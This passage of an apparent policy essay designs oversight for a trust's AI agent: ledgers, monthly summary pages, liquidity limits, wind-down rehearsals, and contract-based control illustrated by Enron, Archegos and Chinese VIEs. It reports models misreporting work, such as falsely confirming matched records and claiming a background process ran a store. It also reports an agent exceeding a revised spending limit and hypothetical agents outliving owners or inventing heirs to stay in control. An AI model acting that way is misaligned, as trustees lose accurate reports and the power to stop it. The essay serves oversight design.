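The models' mistakes matter as much as their scores. In one task, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The trust's agent could make the same error in the instruction field by recording a trustee's passing remark as an approval. In a practice task, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check the costs that a law firm had paid for clients and could claim back. It reported that the two sets of records agreed because both showed a balance of zero. Both balances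 left out $23,500 of these costs, which the firm had wrongly recorded as its own expenses. The model had not opened the document that authorized the firm to recover the costs.

An agent should propose ledger entries and leave the totals to ordinary software, which can prevent some errors. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 710 sets of invoices, contracts and bank statements from invented businesses, some with deliberate contradictions. The best model produced an exactly correct balance sheet for 46% of the sets without contradictions. DeepSeek Chat got 7% of balance sheets right when it calculated the totals itself, and 47% when ordinary software added up its entries.

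Software of this kind cannot check whether an entry is based on the right evidence. In a smaller set of records, Tumpati and colleagues found that 52% of entries with the correct accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents. They also found that telling models where their totals disagreed with their own entries raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points, but made smaller models much worse at reporting contradictions between documents. The trust's ledger should include an account for unresolved items, so that the agent never has to force a match.

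Judgment remains a problem for stronger systems. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, 85% of the strongest group's faulty attempts came from misread instructions or poor professional judgment, and only 13% from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. A second AI may not catch such errors, because different models can make the same ones. In the test by Benchek and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted the same kind of incorrect cost figure after relying on the same source. *AccountAgent* (2026) describes a design in which no single role can both record and approve a transaction. For large transactions, the trust should have a person give the approval.

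It is unclear whether errors still build up as they did in Penrose's test, because neither Digits nor Benchek and colleagues had models close the same books month after month. *StoreBench* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, since most of its seven models scored higher when they ran a simulated store for a full year than on short tasks. But the long and short tests used different software, and running a store is not bookkeeping. In four of nine attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that a background process was running the store, then waited instead of acting.

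The trustees don't have to settle this question before using an agent. If the accountant compares cash with the bank's figures every month and has the differences corrected, an error in the cash balance cannot keep growing for a year. She should check guarantees and valuations separately, since the cash balance can be correct even when they are wrong.

### Getting someone to read it

A complete ledger can still be too long to keep the trustees informed. If twelve companies each have ten transactions a day, reading every entry at half a minute each would take an hour a day. The one entry that matters might be a guarantee among the year's 43,800 entries. The trustees need a few summary pages in the same format every month.

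| Page | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Every entity, its owners, their shares and the reason it exists |
| Debts and guarantees | The total owed to each lender, when it falls due, and the most the trust could have to pay under each guarantee |
| Dealings inside the group | Loans, leases and guarantees between the trust's own companies |
| Cash | Balances that banks have confirmed, and expected payments over the next 90 days |
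| Changes | New entities, lenders, large contracts and valuation methods since last month |
| Unconfirmed items | Whatever the accountant could not match to an outside record, with its value and age |

Guarantees need their own column because a guarantee often adds nothing to the recorded debts while the borrower keeps paying. A company could show debts of $200,000 but end up owing $5 million if a borrower whose loan it guaranteed missed one payment. The debts page should also group loans by lender. If it listed only individual loans above $100,000, an agent could borrow $1 million as twenty loans of $50,000, and none would appear.

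Fixed software should produce these pages from the ledger, so that the agent cannot choose what to leave out. Each figure should link to the entries behind it and their evidence. The agent may add an explanation in prose, but the trustees shouldn't need it. Contracts also need a record of their terms, because an $8,000 rent payment doesn't show that the lease has fourteen years left.

To give trustees a reason to read the monthly pages, the trust can bar the agent from forming entities or taking new loans until two trustees have signed last month's pages. Trustees can sign without reading, so each signer should also pick one figure and trace it to a bank statement or register. If a trustee can't do this in half an hour with the accountant's help, either the ledger or the trustee's understanding of it needs work before the agent adds anything else.

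## Making positions possible to unwind on demand

A trustee who reads the monthly pages and realizes she no longer understands a business needs a way to get the trust's money out of it. Under the draft rule, the agent must be able to turn 90% of the trust's value into cash within 30 days, but the trustees have not yet set a maximum cost or decided what may be left over when the selling stops.

### Time, cost and completeness

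The time allowed for unwinding a position should run from the trustees' order until the money arrives. Similarly, under the US liquidity rule for investment funds, *Liquidity risk management programs* (eCFR), an asset is "convertible to cash" only if the fund can sell it and settle the sale. A signed contract to sell a building would not be enough, because the buyer's loan may still fall through.

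The accountant should measure the cost against the last independent valuation, because an agent that chose the starting figure could make any sale look cheap by setting it low. The rule must also specify whether the cost is a share of the asset's value or of the trust's stake in it. Suppose a company owns a $2 million warehouse and owes $1.5 million on it, so the trust's stake is worth $500,000. The warehouse sells in a hurry for $1.9 million, and brokers' fees and an early-repayment charge add another $100,000 in costs. The $200,000 loss is 10% of the warehouse's value but 40% of the trust's stake.

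Completeness concerns the obligations that remain after the sale. The company may have promised the buyer that the roof was sound, or it may still guarantee another company's loan. The trustees would then have cash they could not safely spend. The agent should list every remaining promise, the most it could cost and the date it ends. A position should count as closed only when no promises remain or the trust has set aside enough cash to cover them.

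### Selling, cancelling, reversing and compensating

An agent can close a position in several ways, which need different people's consent.

| Method | Example | Who must agree | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an asset | Selling a rental building | A buyer, and often a lender | Promises to the buyer |
| Cancelling an obligation | Ending a fifteen-year lease early | The other party, unless the contract has a break clause | Duties that outlast the lease, such as repairs |
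| Reversing a transaction | Returning a machine for a full refund | The seller, unless a law or contract gives a right to cancel | Whatever either side did in the meantime |
| Compensating someone | Paying a tenant whom the agent wrongly evicted | The tenant or a court | The harm itself |

Confusing these methods can leave the trust liable for the debts of a business it no longer owns. If it sells the shipping business, for example, its guarantee of the shipping company's loan continues until the lender releases the trust.

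Software engineers have long distinguished reversing a step from compensating for it. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on AI agents that change course halfway through a task, traces the distinction to 1980s database research on multi-step transactions. If a program could not undo a completed step, it ran another step to offset it, much as a shop might refund the price of a spoiled cake it cannot take back.

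Exact reversal is rare in business. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for it: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Almost every purchase meets neither of the last two conditions, because the seller has the money and must agree to return it. In most cases, the trust will therefore have to sell, cancel or compensate.

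Reversal can also destroy things worth keeping. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a copy saved before an agent's edit, they erased the changes someone else had made after the edit. If the trustees reversed a March merger of two companies, they would have to decide which company should take on each contract signed since.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sensibly concludes that actions nobody can repair need more evidence and independent review beforehand. The trust could let its agent buy listed shares freely but require two trustees to approve an eviction.

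### The arithmetic of selling a stake

Suppose the trust owns $1 million of shares in a small company, and investors trade $200,000 of the company's shares on an average day. Selling more than about 10% of a day's volume may push the price down sharply, so the agent sells at most $20,000 a day.

Days needed = size of stake ÷ (share of volume × daily volume) = $1,000,000 ÷ (10% × $200,000) = 50

Fifty trading days is about ten weeks. A 30-day period contains only about 21 trading days, in which the agent could sell $420,000, so the stake alone would fail a 30-day limit. But the draft rule applies to the trust's total value, and the unsold $580,000 is 5.8% of $10 million. The trust could still comply with one such stake if it could sell nearly everything else in time, but two would break the rule.

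Even slow selling lowers the price. Traders often estimate the effect with a square-root rule:

Fall in price ≈ usual daily price movement × √(size of stake ÷ daily volume)

If the price usually moves 2% a day, selling the whole stake would lower it by about 2% × √5, or 4.5%. The agent would sell the early shares at better prices than the later ones, so its average loss would be about two-thirds of that, or 3%, for a total of $30,000. This is only a rule of thumb, and it becomes less reliable as a seller takes up more of the market.

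The wait adds a larger risk, since the price may rise or fall for unrelated reasons while the agent is selling. If the price moves 2% a day, the proceeds of a 50-day sale would typically be about 8%, or $80,000, above or below what the trustees expected. Selling faster would reduce this uncertainty but would probably mean accepting lower prices.

These figures assume an ordinary market. If trading volume halved and daily movements doubled in a crisis, the sale would take 100 trading days and the average loss would rise to about 8.4%. The trustees are especially likely to want their money in such a market, so the agent should report both sets of figures.

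### Knowing when to leave

The right to unwind protects trustees who no longer understand the holdings, because they can use it without regaining that understanding. A trustee who can't work out why a shipping company guarantees a housing loan can still understand the bank balance that remains after unwinding.

But an exit can come too late. After a delay like the four years that Chernobai and colleagues found for bank losses, a 30-day exit could recover only what remained of the holdings.

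The best reason to limit the cost of unwinding, as well as the time it takes, is that the trustees can then leave before they are sure something is wrong. Suppose leaving costs 3% of the trust's value, while staying would cost 40% if something were seriously wrong. Ignoring lost profits, and assuming that leaving would avoid the whole loss, they should leave once the chance of serious trouble exceeds 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. If leaving cost 20%, that threshold would rise to 50%, and trustees who don't understand the holdings will rarely have evidence that strong.

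The trustees should also agree on warning signs that don't require them to diagnose the problem:

- Fewer than two trustees pass the comprehension test.
- The ledger is more than a week late.
- The accountant cannot confirm items worth more than 5% of the trust's value.
- Nobody has signed the monthly pages for two months.

Any of these should stop the agent from opening new positions. If the problem lasts another 30 days, the agent should start to sell, beginning with whatever costs least to close. Freezing first limits the cost of false alarms, each of which would lose $300,000 if the agent sold immediately at a 3% cost. Any one trustee should also be able to order a freeze, but a full unwinding should require two.

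### The American rule for investment funds

Investors in an ordinary American mutual fund can ask for their money back any day. If the fund owned mostly buildings, it might have to sell them at a discount to pay the investors who left first, and the remaining investors would bear the loss. SEC rule 22e-4 is meant to prevent this. The SEC staff's plain-language guide, *Investment Company Liquidity Risk Management Program Rules* (2017), explains that most funds must sort their investments into four categories at least once a month.

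| Category | What the fund reasonably expects in current market conditions |
|---|---|
| Highly liquid | To have cash within three business days |
| Moderately liquid | To have cash in more than three calendar days but no more than seven |
| Less liquid | To sell within seven calendar days, but wait longer for settlement |
| Illiquid | To be unable to sell within seven calendar days |

In each case, the fund must judge whether it could sell without significantly changing the investment's market value. It may not buy an illiquid investment if illiquid investments would then exceed 15% of its net assets. A fund that mainly holds less liquid assets must also set a minimum for its highly liquid assets.

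A fund can exceed 15% without buying anything, for instance because its other investments lose value, and it does not have to sell at once. The people who run its liquidity program must tell the board within one business day and explain how they will get back to the limit. If the fund is still over the limit after 30 days, the board must reconsider whether the plan serves the fund's interests, and again every 30 days after that. The trust could copy this procedure, since a rule that forced immediate sales would cause some of the losses it was meant to prevent.

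The trust would need to adapt these categories. A fund may classify a position by the amount it reasonably expects to trade, which can be much less than the whole. At $20,000 a day, a fund could sell $60,000 of the small-company stake in three business days. If it never expected to sell more than that at once, it could probably call the entire $1 million stake highly liquid. That makes sense for a fund with a few investors leaving each day, but the trustees may want everything back, so they should base the classification on selling the full position. They should also replace "significantly" with a percentage.

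The SEC last amended the rule in December 2020, and it was still in force in August 2026. *Form N-PORT Reporting* (2026), the SEC's February proposal to change funds' reporting, would leave the agency's 2024 guidance on liquidity programs unchanged.

The draft's requirement to convert 90% of the trust's value to cash within 30 days would in effect ban the rental business, because few buildings sell that quickly at a fair price. The trustees may want some assets that are hard to sell, since these may earn more. They could instead set several deadlines and measure the cost of meeting each one against the trust's own money in the position.

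| Minimum share of the trust's value, counted cumulatively | Longest time to cash | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 days | 2% |
| 60% | 6 months | 7% |
| 90% | 18 months | 12% |

These percentages are only a starting point. The cost limit would also restrict borrowing, because the heavily mortgaged warehouse's 40% loss would exceed the limit at every level.

### The British expectations for trading firms

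A bank's trading business consists largely of contracts, many of which it cannot simply sell. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, therefore looks at whether a bank could close them. The PRA's *Trading activity wind-down* (2022) describes the capabilities a firm needs for an orderly full or partial wind-down. PwC's *PRA strengthens approach to firms' trading wind-down plans* reports that the PRA was concerned that firms lacked these capabilities, even though its existing rules explicitly required them.

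According to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Policy Statement 4/22*, the PRA proposed that firms should test their plans against a scenario with a minimum set of factors, and be able to supply the necessary information, make decisions and refresh the plan. Winding down is one option in a wider recovery plan, and the PRA sets expectations for that plan's governance, fire drills and playbooks (step-by-step instructions).

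The deadline for meeting these expectations was 3 March 2025 (Financial Institutions News), and they were still in the PRA's rulebook in August 2026. They cover only firms that the PRA considers systemically important, that have chosen winding down as an option, and that meet further conditions about how the Bank would handle their failure. In 2026–27 the Bank is also repeating its broader assessment of whether major banks could fail in an orderly way, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes letter to CFOs on firms' preparations* (2026).

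The American rule sets numerical limits that an accountant can check, but a fund could meet them without knowing whom to contact about a lease. The British approach covers this kind of preparation, though supervisors have to judge whether it is good enough. Delaware's draft bill for AICs also includes wind-down plans. The trust needs both a numerical limit and a written plan that states, for each position, who must consent, where the papers are and what to close first.

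### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. It had nearly 3,000 entities in about 50 countries and more than 900,000 derivative contracts, whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Its main holding company left bankruptcy in March 2012 and began paying creditors the next month. The liquidation of its American brokerage took 14 years, ending in September 2022.

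Most of Lehman's counterparties terminated their derivatives within weeks of its bankruptcy, as standard contracts allow. Agreeing who owed what took years, because each contract had to be valued as of a time when few people were trading and prices differed widely. A rule that treated terminated contracts as closed would have counted most of Lehman's as closed by the end of 2008, even though the amounts owed were still unsettled.

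Lehman's structure made it harder to unwind. Its companies shared computer systems and lent money to one another, and the parent collected spare cash from its subsidiaries, which left many of them unable to operate without it. After the bankruptcy, separate administrators in different countries had to claim against each other for money that had once moved within a single group. In London, disputes about which clients' money the brokerage had kept separate reached the UK Supreme Court, which ruled in 2012.

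Nobody can divide the delay precisely between structure and market conditions, because each made the other worse. The disorderly market made contracts hard to value, and the group's tangled structure meant there were more valuations to dispute. Administrators also deliberately caused some of the delay by holding property and other assets until prices improved.

Market conditions probably explain much of the delay in the first few years, but little near the end. American share prices had passed their pre-crisis peak by 2013, nine years before the brokerage's liquidation finished. The London brokerage eventually paid its ordinary creditors in full, with interest, so a shortage of assets cannot be the main reason they waited. Structure, lawsuits and lack of preparation are more likely causes of the later delay, though we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

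The trust has no comparable derivatives, but its original 140 entities in nine jurisdictions could produce similar disputes on a smaller scale. It can prepare by keeping a current list of loans between its companies and leaving each one enough cash to operate for, say, three months if the others fail.

### Cancelling an agent's transactions

Technical systems could make some transactions easier to undo. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) uses the term "rollback" for voiding or undoing what an agent did. Banks already do this for fraudulent payments. The paper suggests that two people could also agree in advance to reverse a trade between their agents if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into ignoring its safeguards.

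Sellers may resist because they cannot predict demand without knowing how many orders will be undone. Easy rollback may also make owners and developers careless, because someone else bears the cost of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues propose insurance terms as a possible answer, such as a premium or a fixed amount that the owner pays per rollback. The trustees would then still have a reason to watch their agent.

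Cancelling a deal before it takes effect is usually simpler than reversing it afterward. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that once an agent has committed to another organization, its owner cannot reverse the deal alone. In their example, a company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realizes that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. They recommend that agents confirm their authority before committing, and that principals get a clearance period in which to intervene.

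The clearance period must be longer than the time it takes to notice a problem and stop the deal. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example from a blockchain, which records transactions in batches called blocks. An agent submits a $50,000 trade that cannot go through for 64 blocks, and a cancellation takes about 20 blocks to become final. The owner therefore has less than about 44 blocks to notice the problem and cancel. If she waits until block 50, the cancellation becomes final only at about block 70, and the trade may go through first. Similarly, if a trustee checks messages every two days and the bank needs a day to stop a payment, a three-day clearance period leaves no margin, and five days would be safer.

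When several systems hold a deal open, their deadlines must also be coordinated. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) covers refundable purchases in which an escrow service holds the payment until both sides have done their part, while the seller reserves the goods. The escrow and the reservation expire on separate clocks, so the protocol adds an earlier deadline, after which the system refuses to complete the order. Otherwise, the seller might issue a ticket just as the escrow service returns the payment.

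Dismissing the agent does not cancel its deals, and Reid and colleagues warn that any agents it created may keep running after it stops. A supplier who has not heard about the dismissal may also be able to hold the trust to a later order, because the law often protects people who reasonably relied on an agent's apparent authority. Technical records may not settle such a dispute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not whether someone validly gave it legal authority. The unwinding plan should therefore list the banks, lenders, partners and suppliers to notify on the first day.

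### Agents that outlive their owners

Unwinding a position on demand assumes that someone is still there to give the order. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents on public blockchains that pay for their own computing from their own wallets. If the owner dies or loses the secret key that controls the agent, the blockchain doesn't record the change. The agent keeps trading until its money runs out, and anyone can revive it later by sending more. There may be no company or court with the power to switch it off.

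The paper is speculative design and documents no agent that outlived its owner in this way, but some of the technology exists. Hu and Fangting cite Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold wallets, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. They also cite The DAO, an investment fund run by blockchain programs. When it failed in 2016, nobody could stop the programs, and this led to a disputed change to the entire network.

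As a remedy, they imagine a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They also describe how it could be abused. Criminals could forge an owner's death to take her agents, or kill her to trigger the transfer. An agent might invent an heir and hire people to pass the heir's identity checks, which would leave the agent in control of itself.

The trust can avoid much of this by making the agent's authority expire. Suppose two trustees must renew it every 90 days, and the wallet sends its contents to the trust's bank-held account if they don't. Nobody has to prove a death, and a false alarm sends the money back to its owner, so a criminal gains little by causing one. But the transfer must work without the agent's cooperation, and it covers only assets in the wallet. The trust should not let the agent put money into any program that lacks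 a similar automatic transfer back to the trust.

### When many owners leave at once

An exit that works for one owner can fail when many use it at once. Suppose 20 trusts each own $1 million of the small company's shares. They cannot each sell 10% of the daily volume, because that would add up to 200% of it. If together they sold half the daily volume, they would need 200 trading days, instead of the 50 that one trust would need alone. Under the square-root rule, the price would fall 20% instead of 4.5%, and this may well be an underestimate for such a large sale. Economists call this a fire sale, in which forced selling lowers prices and so forces others to sell.

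AI agents could make fire sales more common, because many may rely on the same models and react to the same signals. Reid and colleagues compare the danger to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that temporarily erased about $1 trillion from American share values. They suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its trade, and circuit breakers that pause a market. Both would also slow the trustees' exit, so a law giving every owner the right to leave within 30 days would conflict with these stabilizing measures.

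Varying the warning signs that trigger a sale would partly answer the objection. Trusts that all sold whenever the market fell 10% would sell together, but failed comprehension tests and late ledgers occur at different times for different owners. A company that provides agents to many trusts could also limit the trusts' combined stake in any one security. These measures would help less if a fault in a popular model alarmed all its users on the same day.

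Often the trustees don't need to sell. If they have lost confidence in the agent but not in the buildings, they can revoke its authority, keep the buildings and hire a property manager. American funds can similarly pay investors with securities instead of cash. A handover has almost no effect on market prices, but it works only if a newcomer can understand the holdings quickly. A manager could take over twelve companies in two layers far more easily than 140 in six. The limits on entities and layers may therefore reduce fire sales by making it easier to change managers.

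### Rehearsing the exit

A forecast of how an unwinding would go is of little use until someone tests it. Ruth Smith, who runs the Bank of England's work on failing banks, stressed realistic testing and continuing maintenance in her speech *Testing times require time for testing* (2026). The trust could hold a rehearsal every quarter. The accountant, not the agent, would choose a few positions without warning, and someone else would close them using only the ledger and the written plan. The agent should not help, because the trustees may need to exit positions when they no longer trust it.

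The results of one rehearsal might look like this.

| Position | Agent's forecast | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 of the small-company shares | 3 trading days, 0.7% cost | 3 trading days, 0.8% cost | The forecast was about right |
| Cleaning contract | 30 days, no fee | 75 days, $4,000 fee | The contract record omits a notice clause |
| Dormant company | 60 days, $1,000 | Still open after 120 days | A forgotten guarantee prevents its closure |

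Small sales understate the percentage cost of large ones. The whole stake is 20 times the size of the rehearsal sale, so by the square-root rule its percentage cost would be √20, or about 4.5, times higher. A cost of 0.8% in the rehearsal therefore suggests about 3.6% for the whole stake, which is above the proposed 2% limit for assets that the trust counts as cash within 30 days.

The accountant should also time each stage: finding the papers, getting consent, finding a buyer and receiving the money. If consent takes 50 days and finding a buyer takes five, the agent needs to simplify the contract. If the papers take an hour to find but no buyer appears for three months, the trust needs fewer assets of that kind. Calm markets can hide a shortage of buyers, so she should recalculate the sale assuming half the usual trading volume and twice the usual price movement.

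Some rehearsals should take place at awkward moments, such as during a refinancing. Waghmare and Sufi tested a documented method of undoing a change in Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, and found that it did not fully restore the earlier state if the user was halfway through merging two versions. Similarly, a lease that is easy to cancel in most months may be much harder to cancel while the building is for sale.

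The trustees shouldn't put too much weight on a run of successes. If the accountant chose one position at random each quarter and all twelve closed on time over three years, the trustees could be 95% confident only that no more than 22% of positions would fail. She should therefore rehearse closing part of every large position and sample only the small ones. When a position fails to close on time, the agent should open no more of that kind until someone has fixed the cause and a second rehearsal has succeeded.

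## Stopping complexity from moving into contracts

The limits on entities and layers don't stop control by contract, which means directing a business or bearing its gains and losses through agreements instead of ownership. Once the trust's twelve places are full, contracts are the obvious way for the agent to keep growing.

### Replacing a company with four contracts

Suppose one of the trust's companies owns a rental building worth $1 million, has no debts and makes $80,000 a year. The agent sells the building to its caretaker for $1 million and dissolves the company. The caretaker pays $10,000 of his own money and signs four contracts with the trust's housing company:

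- A loan of $990,000 at 5% interest, which the housing company can recover only from the building.
- A management agreement that lets the agent choose tenants, set rents and order repairs for 20 years.
- A profit-share that gives the housing company 95% of the profit left after interest.
- An option to buy the building back at any time for $1.01 million.

| | With the company | With the four contracts |
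|---|---|---|
| Places used under the entity limit | 1 | 0 |
| Who chooses tenants and repairs | The agent | The agent |
| Trust's income in an ordinary year | $80,000 | $78,475 |
| Trust's loss if the building falls to $700,000 | $300,000 | $290,000 |
| Trust's gain if the building rises to $1.3 million | $300,000 | $290,000 |

The trust still bears about 97% of any large change in the building's value. The caretaker has little reason to refuse, since he earns $1,525 a year on the $10,000 he paid and can't lose more than that.

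The trust's definition of an entity doesn't clearly cover this arrangement. The caretaker is a person, so there is no entity to count. Even if he bought the building through his own company, the trust would only have made a loan, without owning any of the company's shares or promising to cover its losses.

A loyal agent could do this too. If a free place under the limit would let it start a business that earns $100,000 a year, and the four contracts cost $20,000 in legal fees, the exchange pays for itself within three months. An agent that maximizes returns under the rule will find this exchange just as it finds cheaper insurance, and it may record all four contracts accurately in the ledger. La Nación reported that Harari, objecting to Argentina's proposal for AI-run companies, warned that they could become experts in legal loopholes. The trust's agent could develop the same expertise while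 working faithfully for its owners.

The trustees are worse off because they now have to read four documents together, each of which looks ordinary by itself, to learn what they used to find in one ownership record. They also face new questions, such as whether the option would bind the caretaker's heirs, or what would happen to the management agreement if he went bankrupt.

### Enron's special purpose entities

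The American energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. A congressional committee counted 3,500 Enron entities, including 441 in the Cayman Islands, according to the Levin Center. Some of the most damaging were special purpose entities that Enron left out of its accounts. Companies form these entities for a narrow task, such as holding one investment.

American accounting practice at the time let a company leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled it and had an investment equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets that stayed at risk throughout. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, described how Enron tried to meet this test with an entity called Chewco.

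Enron shared control of an investment partnership, JEDI, with a Californian pension fund. In 1997 Enron wanted the fund to sell its $383 million share, but without another independent partner, Enron would have had to report JEDI's debts as its own. So it helped an employee, Michael Kopper, set up Chewco to take the fund's place.

| Chewco's money | Amount | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loan | $240 million | Barclays, with a guarantee from Enron |
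| Advance | $132 million | JEDI, the partnership that Chewco was joining |
| "Equity" | $11.5 million | About $0.1 million from Kopper and an associate, and $11.4 million from Barclays |

The last line was meant to supply the required 3%. Barclays' contribution was a loan in substance, but the documents used the word "certificate" for the loan and "yield" for the interest. Barclays could then treat the money as lending while Enron treated it as an owner's investment. Barclays also required $6.6 million in cash as security, and JEDI supplied it. That left less than $5 million at risk, or about 1.3% of the total.

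When Enron corrected its accounts in 2001 to include Chewco and JEDI, its reported debt for 1997 rose by $711 million and its profit for that year fell by $28 million from $105 million. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether the mistake came from carelessness or from people putting their own interests first, because several of those involved refused to discuss it. Kopper and a friend received more than $10 million from an investment of $125,000.

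Enron used later entities, the Raptors, to hide its losses. A company normally hedges an investment by paying an outsider to bear any loss. The Raptors promised to cover falls in Enron's investments, but the main thing they had to pay with was Enron's own shares. They therefore could not pay if the shares and the investments fell together, as happened in late 2000 and 2001. Dealings with the Raptors supplied more than 80% of Enron's reported pre-tax earnings for the second half of 2000. Their closure led to a $544 million charge in October 2001. A similar false hedge could arise if the trust treated the shipping company's guarantee of a housing loan as protection, because the trust would pay both the guarantee and the loan with its own money.

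Enron disclosed a good deal about its dealings with partnerships that its finance chief ran, including the one that invested in the Raptors. Powers and colleagues found these disclosures "obtuse" and thought they didn't convey the substance of the deals. Labels in contracts were no more informative. In 1998 Enron and Chewco renamed 80% of an annual management fee a "required payment". The amount didn't change, but Enron immediately recorded $25.7 million of income that it would otherwise have spread over several years.

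Enron's managers had motives that the trust's agent may lack, so the case is weak evidence of how often an obedient agent would do such things. It is better evidence about the rule, because the fixed 3% threshold gave everyone a figure to aim for, and people then argued over labels instead of asking who would lose money.

### Archegos and its banks

Archegos Capital Management invested the private fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It mainly used total return swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client any gain on a block of shares and the client pays the bank any loss, plus a fee. On a swap over $100 million of shares, a 10% rise earns the client $10 million and a 10% fall costs it the same. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so it becomes their legal owner and the client doesn't appear on the shareholder list.

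American law requires investors to disclose stakes above 5% of a listed company. Financial Advisor reported that, according to prosecutors, Hwang typically bought ordinary shares until he neared that line, then switched to swaps. Some of his positions equaled more than half of a company's shares. Business Insider reported that the SEC put his position in GSX Techedu, a Chinese education company, at 70%.

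The CFTC, which regulates derivatives in the US, alleged that Archegos spread its trades over at least eight banks and other firms, each of which saw only a fraction of the total. If eight banks each had a swap on 6% of a company and Archegos directly owned another 4.9%, its total position would be 52.9%, but no bank's records would show more than 6%. The banks asked about the rest, and the CFTC alleged that Archegos misled them about its size and how easily it could sell.

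In March 2021 several of the share prices fell, and Archegos could not pay. Its banks lost about $10 billion, just over half of it at Credit Suisse (Hetzner, 2021). A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

Hidden positions explain only part of these losses. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a committee of its directors, found that the bank's staff had all the information they needed to see the danger. Archegos had repeatedly exceeded the bank's risk limits, and nobody forced it back under them. According to NBC Philadelphia, the investigators thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank, but also that the risks had been "in plain sight from at least September 2020".

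The trustees are in a better position than the banks because every contract is their own. But a list arranged by counterparty would show them only eight modest swaps with eight banks, so the ledger should also add up the trust's exposure to each underlying asset across all its contracts. A total above the agreed limit should automatically stop the agent from adding to that exposure.

### Chinese companies that foreigners hold by contract

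China restricts foreign ownership in some industries, including parts of the internet business. Since Sina listed on Nasdaq in 2000, many Chinese companies have raised foreign money anyway through a structure called a variable interest entity (VIE). Foreign investors buy shares in a holding company, often in the Cayman Islands. The holding company owns a Chinese subsidiary, which signs contracts with the company that has the licenses and runs the business. Chinese citizens, often the founders, own the licensed company's shares.

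| Contract | What it replaces |
|---|---|
| Loan to the founders, who put the money into the licensed company | Paying for shares |
| Power of attorney over the founders' votes | A shareholder's vote |
| Service agreement with a fee close to the company's profit | Dividends |
| Option to buy the founders' shares if the law allows it | The right to take ownership |
| Pledge of the founders' shares | Security if the founders break the other contracts |

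These contracts are nearly the same as the caretaker's, but on a far larger scale. Alibaba, which used such contracts for some of its businesses, raised $25 billion when it listed in New York in 2014.

Three years earlier, Alibaba's investors had seen such control end. Yahoo, which then owned about 43% of the company, disclosed in May 2011 that Alibaba's payments business, Alipay, had passed to a company controlled by the founder, Jack Ma. Ma said China's licensing rules for payment companies had made the transfer necessary. After months of negotiation, Alibaba received a right to between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay was later sold or listed.

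A company can also lose control of a business over something smaller than a change in licensing rules. In 2010 GigaMedia, a Taiwanese games company, lost control of its Chinese business T2CN after its head refused to hand over the company seals, which Chinese firms use to authorize documents. GigaMedia had to remove T2CN from its accounts.

Most of these structures have lasted, and Chinese regulators have largely tolerated them. But the contracts depend on the founders' cooperation and on courts that may see them as a way around the law. The caretaker's contracts would have a similar weakness. If the building tripled in value, he would have about $2 million to gain by disputing the option.

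### How accountants test for control

After Enron's collapse, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, replaced the old test with a 2003 rule called FIN 46. The rule introduced the term "variable interest entity" for an entity whose shareholders don't really bear its risks or control it, and the Chinese structures later took the name. Any company that stood to bear most of such an entity's expected losses or receive most of its expected gains had to consolidate it.

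This looked beyond share ownership, but companies could still design entities to avoid it. Suppose a bank sponsors an entity with $1 billion of assets, and a model predicts average losses of $1 million. An outside investor who agrees to bear the first $2 million of losses might take on most of that average loss. The bank could then leave the entity off its balance sheet, even though it might have to bear nearly all the losses in a disaster. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets onto its balance sheet from investment vehicles that it had sponsored but not consolidated.

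Under a stricter rule that took effect in 2010, a company must consolidate a variable interest entity if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results and if its share of the losses or benefits could be significant. Citigroup's reported assets rose by about $137 billion when it adopted this and a related rule, which gives some idea of how much the previous test had left out.

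IFRS 10, the international standard that took effect in 2013, applies one test to every kind of entity. An investor controls an entity if it has power over the entity, is exposed to, or has rights to, returns that vary with the entity's results, and can use its power to affect those returns. The last condition separates an owner from a manager who is paid to make decisions for others. The board that writes the standards reviewed IFRS 10 in 2022 and concluded that it was working as intended, though applying it takes considerable judgment.

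If the caretaker had bought the building through a company, the trust would probably have to consolidate that company under either standard, because the agent runs the building and the trust bears most of its gains and losses. If he bought it in his own name, the trust would have no entity to consolidate. Accounting rules on sales might still keep the building in the trust's accounts, since the trust can buy it back at any time.

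Neither standard would have covered Archegos's swaps, because gaining and losing with a company's share price is not control of that company, however large the position. The standards do cover the Chinese structures, but consolidated accounts can include the licensed company's cash and profits as if the foreign investors' holding company owned it, with the weakness of the contracts disclosed in the notes. The trust should therefore count a business it controls by contract toward the entity limit, but shouldn't assume it could recover money from that business as easily as from a company it owns.

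### Standard records for contracts

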